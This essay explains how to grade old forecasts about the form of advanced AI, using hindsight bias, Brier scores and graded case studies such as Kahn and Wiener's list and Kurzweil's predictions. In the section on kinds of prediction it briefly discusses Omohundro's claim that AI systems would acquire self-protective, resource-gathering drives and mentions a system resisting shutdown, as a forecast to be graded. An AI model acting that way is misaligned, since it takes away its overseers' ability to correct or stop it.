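# How to grade past predictions about the form advanced AI would take

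## What grading a prediction involves

People have made forecasts about artificial intelligence since the 1950s, many of which give a date by which a machine will match human beings at some task, or at all of them. A prediction about form instead concerns how advanced AI will be organised, such as whether it will be one system or many, general or specialised, and a tool that people use or an agent that acts for itself. Two views have dominated the debate about form. In the single-agent view, advanced AI will be, or act as, one unified system pursuing its own goals. The rival view is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model that the engineer Eric Drexler published in 2019. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a growing collection of AI services, each a system that delivers a bounded result for a task using bounded resources and time.

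As of December 2026, people who predicted AI services and people who predicted AI agents can both cite the same products as evidence that they were right. A single leading model can write code, answer medical questions and play video games. Companies sell access to these models, and a customer who asks for a translation gets only a translation, which is close to what Drexler meant by a service. The same models also work as agents, often in teams, taking long series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. When the Claude app changed in September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that Claude was "becoming a general agent in its own right". The change went first to subscribers on two paid plans, so each side can still emphasise the part that fits its prediction. More facts about the app would probably not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what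 the old predictions meant and how to grade them.

### Why form is harder to grade than a date

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence blog post, provides an easy case for comparison. It scores ten forecasts its author made that January. In each of five fields, the author had named an easier task that they gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that they gave about a 20% chance. One of the 80% tasks was to solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July, several AI systems earned perfect marks at the Olympiad. This forecast is easy to grade because it had a date, a probability and an event that nobody disputes.

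Even in this list, some wording was hard to grade. One forecast gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write such a paper. The author, who had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, called the forecast ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". The author also admitted picking tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI systems too. Precise predictions are simpler to grade, but they may be a skewed sample of what people believe about the future.

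Predictions about form seldom come with a probability or a deadline. Commenters in *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an online discussion, remark that Drexler reasons about the shape of possible technologies and has almost stopped saying when they will arrive. If the forecaster sets no date, the grader has to choose one, and that choice can determine the grade. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". Two months later, as Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), he called them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. If Karpathy had been grading an undated forecast that useful AI would take the form of agents, he might well have failed it in October and passed it in December.

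Forecasts about form are also often mixed with advice. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, Drexler writes that his framework "anticipated this direction" of AI development, and later that the work is "not an exercise in prediction". He can sincerely say both, because he describes a way of building AI that he thinks possible and wants people to choose, and also notices that developers have been moving that way. But a recommendation should not count as a failed forecast if people ignore it or as a successful one if they happen to follow it. The single-agent side raises a similar difficulty, since those who warn of a powerful unified agent usually hope their warning will keep people from building one.

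The meaning of a prediction's terms can also change. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a "tool" which answers questions and leaves the acting to people "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broadly human-level ability. His critics replied that agents would be more useful, or that tools were not an obvious default. In 2023, people discussed who had been right in a forum thread titled *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One commenter thought development was clearly heading toward the agents that Karnofsky's opponents had feared. Another thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because the systems of 2023 were far more general than the tool camp had expected but "extremely non-agentic". A third thought the distinction between tools and agents had been confused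 from the start.

All three were judging the same systems, but by different standards. The first commenter judged the direction in which the systems were changing. The second, when pressed, granted that they were "agentic relative to a rock" but compared them with what one would expect of a machine able to pass the entrance test for American law schools. "Unified" is just as ambiguous. It can mean a single running program, many copies with the same training, or many different systems that never work against one another. "Service" can describe a way of charging customers or a limit on what a system does.

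The first commenter did usefully write down resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a prediction came true or failed. The commenter would admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without a human in the loop, and could not learn as they went. This would not apply if an agreement to slow down explained the result.

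### Four kinds of prediction, four tests

A grader first needs to know what kind of claim a prediction makes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, only 95 of which said when it would arrive, and proposed four kinds of prediction. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, applied the scheme to five well-known cases. The examples in the table below come from the 2014 paper, and the last column describes what grading each kind requires.

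| Kind | Example | What a grader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test (pass for human in written conversation) by 2000 | Whether the event happened by the date |
| Scenarios | If someone builds human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, mass unemployment will follow | Whether the condition came about, and only then whether the result followed |
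| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer will produce AI | Whether anyone carried out the plan, and only then whether it worked |
| Issues and metastatements | AI systems in general will show certain, potentially dangerous, behaviours | How far the claim holds across the systems that exist |

Most predictions about form fall in the lower three rows. A scenario whose condition never came about is untested, as is a plan that nobody tried, and it would be a mistake to grade either as a success or a failure. If the condition may still come about, the right grade is "not yet due". Grading a metastatement requires particular care in working out how much it claims. In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would acquire "drives" to protect themselves and gather resources, even if nobody had programmed these in. Armstrong and colleagues divided this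 into a weak claim, that such drives could emerge, and a strong one, that they very probably would. They thought the weak claim was nearly certain and the strong one depended on several unproved assumptions. A single system that resists being switched off confirms the weak claim but gives much less support to the strong one.

Armstrong and colleagues' assessment of Hubert Dreyfus is an example of a full grading. Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, published a combative paper called *Alchemy and AI* in 1965. He argued that the field ran in cycles, with early success leading to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He also argued that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, and that researchers were neglecting context and the unconscious side of recognising things. The three graders judged him partially vindicated. They found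 much of the paper astonishingly prescient for its date, and right for the right reasons, but marked him down for going too far. He had written that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and had advised anyone who wanted intelligent machines to think in the long run about non-digital ones. By 2014, digital computers beat every human at chess and translated most passages understandably. Dreyfus later said that he had never called achievements in AI impossible, but the graders refused to count this because the 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit to progress.

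A grader in 2026 would probably be harsher on Dreyfus. Digital computers now handle ambiguous language routinely, so his claim that they could not has proved false, though his observation about cycles of enthusiasm still describes the decades after 1965 fairly well. The grade can change even though the text has not, because an issue or metastatement with no date attached can lose marks whenever someone builds a system that contradicts it.

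To grade such a text, someone has to extract a testable claim from it, which gives the grader a good deal of power. Armstrong and Sotala's rule is to look for the most reasonable testable version, without weakening or strengthening the argument according to whether one likes it. They cite Schopenhauer's satirical advice to debaters to stretch an opponent's thesis as wide as possible and keep one's own narrow. A grader who used this trick on AI predictions would read "services" as "no general models at all" and "single agent" as "systems that sometimes act by themselves", or do the reverse.

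### Vagueness, partial credit and selective memory

The Dreyfus case contains three problems that recur whenever people grade old forecasts. The first is vagueness, where a text allows several readings that earn different grades. For instance, "may be near" could mean five years or fifty.

Graders have to decide how much partial credit to give a prediction that came out partly right, late or nearly right. This is especially hard with a conjunctive prediction, which is true only if several separate parts are all true. The resolution criteria from the 2023 forum thread are conjunctive. If the best systems in 2028 take long series of actions but do not learn as they go, the commenter will not have failed under the stated rule, but the rule doesn't set how much credit to give.

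Selective memory means remembering correct predictions and forgetting wrong ones, and also misremembering what one used to think. Psychologists call part of this hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, or to remember their own forecast as more accurate than it was. Hindsight reinterpretation is a related fault in which people, knowingly or not, choose a reading of an old text because it fits what later happened.

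*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is a technical report describing the basic experiment on remembered forecasts, which was published in a journal in 1975. The experiment concerned President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before a trip, students at two Israeli universities gave each of fifteen possible outcomes a probability from 0 to 100%. The outcomes included Nixon meeting Mao at least once and, for the Soviet trip, the two countries agreeing on a joint space programme. The students did not know that there would be a second round. Weeks or months after the trip, Fischhoff and Beyth gave just under 120 of them the same list in a different order and asked them to repeat their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten, to give the ones they would have given at the time. Finally, the students reported which outcomes they believed had happened.

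About three quarters of the students remembered, on balance, giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 84% after three to six months and 67% after two weeks, a difference just short of the usual threshold of statistical significance. For events they believed had not happened, 57% erred in the expected direction, remembering lower probabilities than they had given, but this could be chance. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical answers. On those lines, students who had first given an event a 30% probability remembered giving it about 65% if they thought it had happened, and about 26% if they thought it had not. These figures are rough, because some points on the lines rest on five or fewer judgements.

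They also asked students who had made no forecast what they would have said before the trip, and the answers leaned the same way. This matters for AI because most people who now grade a 2019 forecast never wrote down what they themselves expected that year.

Later evidence is mixed for the version of hindsight bias in which people learn an outcome and then estimate what they would have thought without knowing it, and firmer for the version in which they recall what they actually thought. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, lists three replications of a related Fischhoff experiment on the first version. Two failed, and one, with 890 participants, succeeded. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the reverse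 of the classic effect, but still remembered their own expectations as closer to what had happened than they had been. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports a similar memory error among 399 people, who recalled their confidence before a task as closer to their actual performance than it had been.

Feeling sure of one's memory does not seem to prevent hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants returned to scenarios they had judged before. When they only recognised a scenario, they rated the true outcome about 11 percentage points more likely than when the scenario seemed new. When they said they remembered their earlier answer exactly, the difference was about 25 points. The practical remedy is to grade the words written at the time, as Armstrong and colleagues did with Dreyfus,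 and to ignore what anyone, including the author, later remembers them meaning.

### Scores, ratios and baselines

When a forecaster states a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The 80% forecast about the Olympiad problem scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If every AI system had failed on the problem, the forecast would have scored (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time.

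Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*. The forecaster's expected score is then *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope as *p* changes is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*, and exaggerating in either direction makes it worse. The score is still unreliable if the question is vague. The 20% forecast about a mathematics paper scores 0.64 if a grader decides at the end of the year that it was fulfilled and 0.04 if not, and that decision depends on whether "write a paper" includes the writing.

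Most predictions about form carry no probability, so a likelihood ratio is often more useful. It compares how probable an observation was under two rival views. If holders of the first view should have given some development a 60% chance and holders of the second 20%, seeing it favours the first view by three to one. A reader who began with even odds should move to three to one, or 75% confidence in the first view. A reader who began with odds of one to four on the first view should move to three to four, or about 43%, and may still reasonably prefer the second. The ratios from independent observations multiply, but five companies launching much the same product in one season amount to little more than one observation.

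The weak point of this calculation is the 60% and the 20%, because people usually estimate them afterwards, when hindsight bias will tempt supporters of either view to say that they had expected the development all along. A grader can check the estimates by working out what the development's absence would have shown. Under the first view, the chance of absence was 40%, and under the second it was 80%, so absence would have favoured the second view by two to one. A grader who would not have accepted that result should not claim the three to one for the first view either.

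A baseline is what a simple rule, or an informed person of the time, would have predicted. Suppose someone forecast in 2019 that AI developers would still be using deep learning, the training of large neural networks, several years later. The forecast came true, but deep learning already dominated the field, so the rule "expect more of the same" gave the same answer. If the forecaster gave it a 95% chance and an informed contemporary gave it 90%, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.01, which hardly differ, and the likelihood ratio between them is barely above one. If the forecaster instead gave 70% to a claim that the contemporary gave 20%, and it came true, their scores would be 0.09 and 0.64, and the forecaster would have shown some knowledge beyond the baseline.

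Dreyfus's half-right paper deserves more credit when it is compared with a baseline, the informed opinion of its day. That opinion had been optimistic since 1955, when the founders of the field proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College and expected a significant advance on problems such as machine use of language. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal careful and plausible for its time, but badly wrong. They also thought that readers in 1965 had good reason to doubt Dreyfus. A grader who knows what happened in the following decades will be inclined to call his warnings obvious, because it is hard to appreciate how odd they sounded then. The baseline, like the forecast, therefore has to come from documents of the period.

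## Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations and other forecasts graded by panels

Three people could grade Dreyfus by reading one paper closely, but someone grading a hundred forecasts from many fields usually gathers a panel of experts and combines their individual marks. The best-known example is the grading of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, before he co-founded the Hudson Institute and turned to the long-term future. The book lists one hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", ranging from business computers to human hibernation.

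### Eight judges and a five-point scale

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges from industry and universities grade the list at the turn of the century. Albright described them as knowledgeable technologists and futurists. Working separately, they marked each item from 1 to 5. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant the prediction was just wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright averaged the marks for each forecast, and about 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

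The averaging rule can give odd results. If seven judges mark a forecast "Okay" and the eighth marks it "Not Yet", the average is 17/8, or 2.125, and the forecast fails even though seven of the eight think it came true. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the forecast passes, though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. The results are odd because the scale combines two questions, whether the thing happened and how impressive it was to foresee it. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied long-range forecasting for a charitable grant-maker, points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) that averaging marks on a ranked scale is technically improper, though he guesses that it made little difference to the overall picture.

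Some items would divide any panel. Albright's judges split on "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". A judge who takes the words literally would pass it on the basis of any new exercise machine, but one who assumes that Kahn and Wiener meant something as radical as hibernation would fail it.

The judges gave one of their worst ratings to a forecast of "The use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining" and several other purposes, including generating power. Yet Soviet engineers used nuclear explosives after 1967 for digging and for putting out gas-well fires. The panel presumably took the forecast to mean routine use, which never happened. A judge who required only that somebody use them could have counted the forecast as correct.

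Automated grocery and department stores, also on the list, are hard to grade for a different reason. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, wrote that such stores were technically feasible but that people did not want them. The forecast was therefore right about what engineers could build but wrong if it meant where people would shop. Forecasters may be worse at the second kind of question. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked American predictions from those decades against what happened and found that those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

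The futurist Andy Hines later graded the same hundred items alone, curious because Albright's figure was well below the roughly 67% he had found for forecasts he and some colleagues had made. Grading as strictly as he could, he judged that 49% had clearly occurred by the end of the century and another 25% were close. His result only weakly confirms the panel's, since he knew Albright and had read his paper first. His count of near misses is more useful because it shows how much the score depends on them. The list scores 49% if near misses get no credit, about 62% if they get half credit, and 74% if they get full credit.

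Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. The panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, and half or fewer in every other field, including health, materials, defence and aerospace. Albright attributed the gap to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication equipment was steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. If he is right, anyone who extended those trends would have made many of the same forecasts, so much of the 80% should be credited to that baseline. A forecast can also be judged correct despite a large error of degree. Kay thought that someone in 1966 who extrapolated from past progress would have expected too much in almost every area and too little in electronics. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the panel's four best-rated items, but a forecaster could have written those words while greatly underestimating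 what the computers would do.

### What Muehlhauser made of the same marks

Muehlhauser accepted Albright's figure of 45% and did not grade the hundred items again, because he thought Albright's method reasonable enough that a second count would add little. Albright concluded from the result that forecasters should look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies. Muehlhauser, however, thought it hard to tell whether 45% was even a good result, since nobody in 1967 had polled other experts on the same items and many of the items were ambiguous.

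Muehlhauser was more willing to judge how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They introduced the list by writing that for each item one could find "a responsible opinion" that it was very likely to arrive before 2000. Taken literally, this means only that somebody sensible held each opinion, and no later event could refute that. But they added, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive in time. He also considered a milder reading, in which they agreed only that most of the items had a "great likelihood", meaning perhaps 65% to 90%.

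He bases the stronger reading on a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between one to five and five to one correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If every item on the first list was more likely than any item on the second could be, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83%. That assumption is doubtful, because "less likely" may describe the second list as a whole and allow some overlap.

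By Albright's count, 45 of Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts came true, so they were overconfident whether we read each forecast as 90% or 65% likely. Giving every forecast 90% produces an average Brier score of 0.45, and giving every forecast 65% produces about 0.29. Both are worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. At 65%, however, the verdict depends on how near misses are treated. If Hines's close calls count as hits, 74% of the forecasts came true, and 65% was slightly too cautious.

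Kahn and Wiener also denied, as Drexler did half a century later, that their work was an attempt to predict. Muehlhauser applies their denial to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book but not to the list, which he thinks reads most naturally as a set of predictions. He is right to separate the two. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a "surprise-free" scenario could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have less than one chance in a hundred, so a grader cannot call such a scenario a bad forecast just because it didn't happen.

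### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result with different rules. They searched for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, documents from a US Army study project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by an army intelligence officer. From these they extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out anything too vague to assess and removed the forecasters' caveats, so a claim that a technology might be available if certain research succeeded became a claim that it would be available.

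The graders were ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army, all with doctorates and 20 to 30 years of experience. Each graded only the statements in fields they felt they knew, so each statement had between four and ten graders. A statement counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the developed world, someone had built the system and proved it in tests, put it on sale, or begun to use it, even experimentally. The graders could also give partial credit of about 0.25 for "somewhat true", 0.5 for "half true" and 0.75 for "mostly true". Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing grade rather than an average, giving extra weight to the graders who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

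The 81 statements had an average mark of 0.76. When Kott and Perconti counted every statement with a mark of at least 0.5 as correct, 81% were correct. They then judged for themselves whether each statement pointed towards a line of research that had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. This was a much easier test, and 89% passed. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which does this kind of research, so they were partly judging whether their own field had been worth pursuing.

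The rule for success explains part of the contrast with less flattering studies. Kott and Perconti cite Fye and colleagues (2013), who found only 14% of technology forecasts successful when the horizon was eleven years or more. In that study, the gap between the predicted year and the actual one could be at most 30% of the forecast's total length. A forecast made in 1996 for 2020 looks 24 years ahead, so the technology would have to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If it went on sale in 2005, the forecast would fail under that rule but pass under Kott and Perconti's. Their rule suits an army that wants to know what it could buy by a given date. It would settle little about the form of AI, because one working AI service and one working general agent would each satisfy it, and the dispute is mostly over which will prevail.

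Some of the 81 statements were also very easy to get right. "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield" was a safe prediction in 1999. Others contradict each other. O'Hanlon forecast that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while the novel put one on an aerial gunship. At most one of these can be right, and a reader in 2000 would have had to choose, so the average for the whole pool cannot show how far that reader should have trusted any one source. Kott and Perconti declined to compare the forecasters, partly because they had removed the discussions of uncertainty that O'Hanlon and others had supplied.

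O'Hanlon had contributed to 33 of the statements, more than any other source. In the same year, he set out to "grade my own homework" in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon, 2018), grouping technologies by how fast he had expected them to change. In a companion paper, he called his estimates mostly correct but admitted that in several areas he had forecast rapid progress where it was moderate, or the reverse. Checking only whether a technology is available would miss these errors about speed.

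### What the graders knew

Experts are useful graders because they know about developments a layperson may not have heard of, such as a prototype tested in another country. Expertise helps less with vague wording and can even hide it, since an expert easily supplies a sensible meaning without noticing. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that their graders had to make assumptions about what the forecasters meant, usually without stating them, and that different graders may have made different assumptions. Six of the seven graders who marked the statement "A combat air platform will use tilt-rotor" gave it 0.5, and the seventh gave it 0. The US military had been flying a tilt-rotor transport in war zones for about a decade by then, so the six presumably deducted half a point because of the word "combat".

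Neither study had non-experts grade the same items, which would have shown how much expertise affected the results. Specialists might grade more generously because they know of more borderline successes, or more harshly because they know how badly some of those work.

Judges who know the outcome can also grade a forecast too generously or too harshly. They can reinterpret a vague forecast to fit what happened, which improves its grade. But on Albright's scale they also had to consider how remarkable a prediction was, which hindsight bias would lead them to underrate. Suppose six judges give a forecast a 2, one gives it a 1 and one gives it a 3. Its average of 2 is just low enough to pass. If the judge who gave the 1 had found the prediction a little less remarkable in retrospect and given it a 2, it would have failed.

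Graders have to learn the outcome eventually, but they could decide what a forecast means before they do. In the military study, Kott and Perconti themselves reworded the statements in the late 2010s, when they already had a good idea which technologies had arrived. They also finished two years before 2020, and a few of the Army project's forecasts were for 2025, so some forecasts counted as failures may not have been due yet.

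Grading only the technologies that somebody forecast leaves out those that nobody did, so a list of predictions can score 100% and still omit the most important development of its period. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps their study's most serious limitation, and warn that an army can suffer as badly from a weapon it failed to foresee as from a forecast that proved wrong. In the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, an online post about past predictions, one reader thought it worse for futurists to have missed home computers and the web than to have promised too much.

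### Can these studies support firm conclusions?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead. He found a few, including Albright's and Kott and Perconti's, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

His first reason is ambiguous wording. One forecast from 1964 expected automation to advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 1997, so the forecast was right if chess is enough, but wrong on more demanding readings. Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are. Getting half their forecasts right is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance,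 but a bad one if they gave each 90%. Graders usually lack a baseline to show how hard the forecasts were. He adds that forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate, since nobody planned to check, and that few studies could show why one method did better than another.

Defenders of panels can reply that ambiguity has a limited effect. Muehlhauser grants that a vague forecast can be plainly true or false if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. In the military study, 71 of the 81 final marks were either 0 or 1, which is some evidence that most items were clear enough. But Kott and Perconti had already discarded the vaguest statements and resolved the disagreements. They call agreement between their graders high but give no figure.

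Grading forecasts without human judgement is also hard. Muehlhauser commissioned a study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), that used written rules and public records instead of a panel. Mullins drew 761 usable forecasts from sixteen documents, including *The Year 2000*, but could verify only 435. The rules also treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In notes to his Open Philanthropy post, Muehlhauser describes a 1975 forecast about which antennas deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by thirteen years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A sensible judge would have marked it correct, since the forecast was about what the stations would have in 1985.

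The same notes suggest that it is better to name judges when the forecast is made, which is no longer possible for Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. Naming judges gives a vague question a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology.

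Another defence is that forecasts should not be judged by their accuracy. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is a fair standard for a planning office, but it is harder to apply than a panel's because the grader must know what people would have decided without the forecast. It also doesn't show which of two predictions was right.

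A panel's comparison between groups of forecasts is more reliable than its overall score. A lenient panel should be lenient in every field, so leniency alone would not produce Albright's gap between computing and everything else. Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Their 38 statements about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. The difference was statistically significant whether they counted half-true statements as correct (P = 0.0044) or not (P = 0.035). The two panels had different judges and rules, and both found that forecasts about information technology came true more often, but neither result shows whether the people who made those forecasts had more insight or an easier subject.

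## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, graded four times

Several graders, each with different rules, have scored the predictions of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, with results from 7% to 86%. Kurzweil, who built early text scanners and a reading machine for blind people, is also known for his "law of accelerating returns", the thesis that the power of information technology grows exponentially. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, published at the end of 1998, describes life in 2009, 2019 and later years as though he were already there. The predictions have dates, so graders do not have to choose when to check them, but they still have to decide what counts as one prediction and how much of it has to be right.

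### Four sets of rules

Of the four gradings, Kurzweil's own gives the highest score. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and called 115 of them (78%) entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true in the next year or two, which brings the total to 127 (86%). He called 17 partially correct and three wrong.

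The book is also one of the five cases that Armstrong and colleagues examined alongside Dreyfus's paper, and Stuart Armstrong organised two volunteer gradings of it. For the first, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. In a second *Assessing Kurzweil* post, he describes recruiting volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology section. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated them from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A separate group, from a site where volunteers earned points for good works, rated 30% true and 57% false.

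In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people returned 3,078 ratings. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported the totals as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The lowest score comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who graded Kurzweil in 2022 as part of a wider study of futurists. He used a list of predictions from Wikipedia and passed 4 of the 59 he thought clear enough to rate, or 7%. Including a few doubtful items would make the score 7 of 62, or 11%.

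| Grader | Text | Unit of counting | Scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself, 2010 | The book's predictions for 2009 | 147 predictions | Correct, essentially correct, partially correct, wrong | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | The book's predictions for 2009 | 172 statements | Five points, from true to false | 42% of ratings true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | The book's predictions for 2019 | 105 statements | Five points, from true to false | 24% of ratings true or weakly true |
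| One programmer, 2022 | Wikipedia's list, covering several books and dates | 59 predictions | True as written, or not | 7% true |

Differences in which predictions were graded explain only a small part of the gap between these scores. Kurzweil and the nine volunteers graded the same chapter, so the 44-point difference between their scores comes from the graders and their rules. The volunteers' score for the 2019 predictions was 18 points lower than for the 2009 ones, though the group of volunteers was also different. Luu's list mixes the two years, with 15 items about 2009 and about 40 about 2019. At the volunteers' rates, such a mixture would score about 29%, which is 13 points below their score for 2009. By this rough estimate, the difference in predictions accounts for about a sixth of the 79 points between Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%.

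Luu chose the Wikipedia list because Peter Diamandis, a business partner of Kurzweil's, had cited it in support of the 86% figure. Kurzweil had calculated the 86% from other statements, so Luu's 7% shows only that the list does not support that figure.

### Counting the predictions

There is no agreed count of the predictions in the 2009 chapter. Armstrong first counted 63 paragraphs of them, and later divided the same material into 172 statements. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an article by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil told a blogger that January that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. By October he counted 147. He now called 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, and the number he called partially correct had risen by 14. The share he graded entirely or essentially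 correct fell from 94% to 86%, although he was grading the same book.

Splitting a passage into separate statements can raise a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", and that local roads were still mostly conventional. In a trial run, Armstrong marked the whole passage false because highways that steer cars did not exist. In the full study it became two statements, and one volunteer recalled marking the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true. That made the passage half right, though the volunteer thought the remark about local roads was trivial. Another reader defended the split because "A, though B" asserts two separate things. That is logically correct, but predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional took little foresight.

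Splitting predictions can also lower the score, because several statements may all depend on one earlier claim, as a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out. Suppose a text makes four correct predictions and one mistaken one, and also states three consequences of the mistaken one. Counting the mistake and its consequences as one prediction gives four out of five, or 80%, while counting them separately gives four out of eight, or 50%.

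### When every part has to be right

In the trial run, Armstrong had drawn ten of the 63 paragraphs at random and graded each as a whole. He judged five to some extent true, four to some extent false, and one impossible to classify. A commenter who graded the same ten gave Kurzweil only 10 to 20%. The commenter thought the scores differed mainly because Armstrong would accept a paragraph as weakly true if most of it was right, while the commenter wanted every part to be basically right. The commenter added that grading each sentence separately would have raised the score.

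In one of the ten paragraphs, Kurzweil predicted that cables would be disappearing and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and keyboards would be communicating by short-range wireless. Armstrong called this weakly true because wireless components had become more common. The stricter commenter called it false because wired mice, displays and printers were still everywhere. Another reader graded the five devices separately, and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three. The three graders largely agreed about the state of office equipment but differed over how to grade the prediction.

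Such a paragraph is a conjunctive prediction, so its score depends heavily on the marking rule. Suppose it makes five independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true. All five will be true with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The most likely result, with a 41% chance, is that exactly four are true. An averaging grader then gives the paragraph 80%, and an all-or-nothing grader gives it zero. If every paragraph of a text turned out this way, the two graders would report 80% and 0% for the text while agreeing on every fact. Over many paragraphs with these odds, their scores would settle near 80% and 33%.

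Assuming independence makes the all-or-nothing rule look harsher than it often is. Claims about one technology tend to be right or wrong together, and if the five claims always were, the whole paragraph would be true 80% of the time. Comparing an all-or-nothing score with 100% is still unfair, because a forecaster who was right about four claims in five, which is very good ten years ahead, might score anywhere from 33% to 80%.

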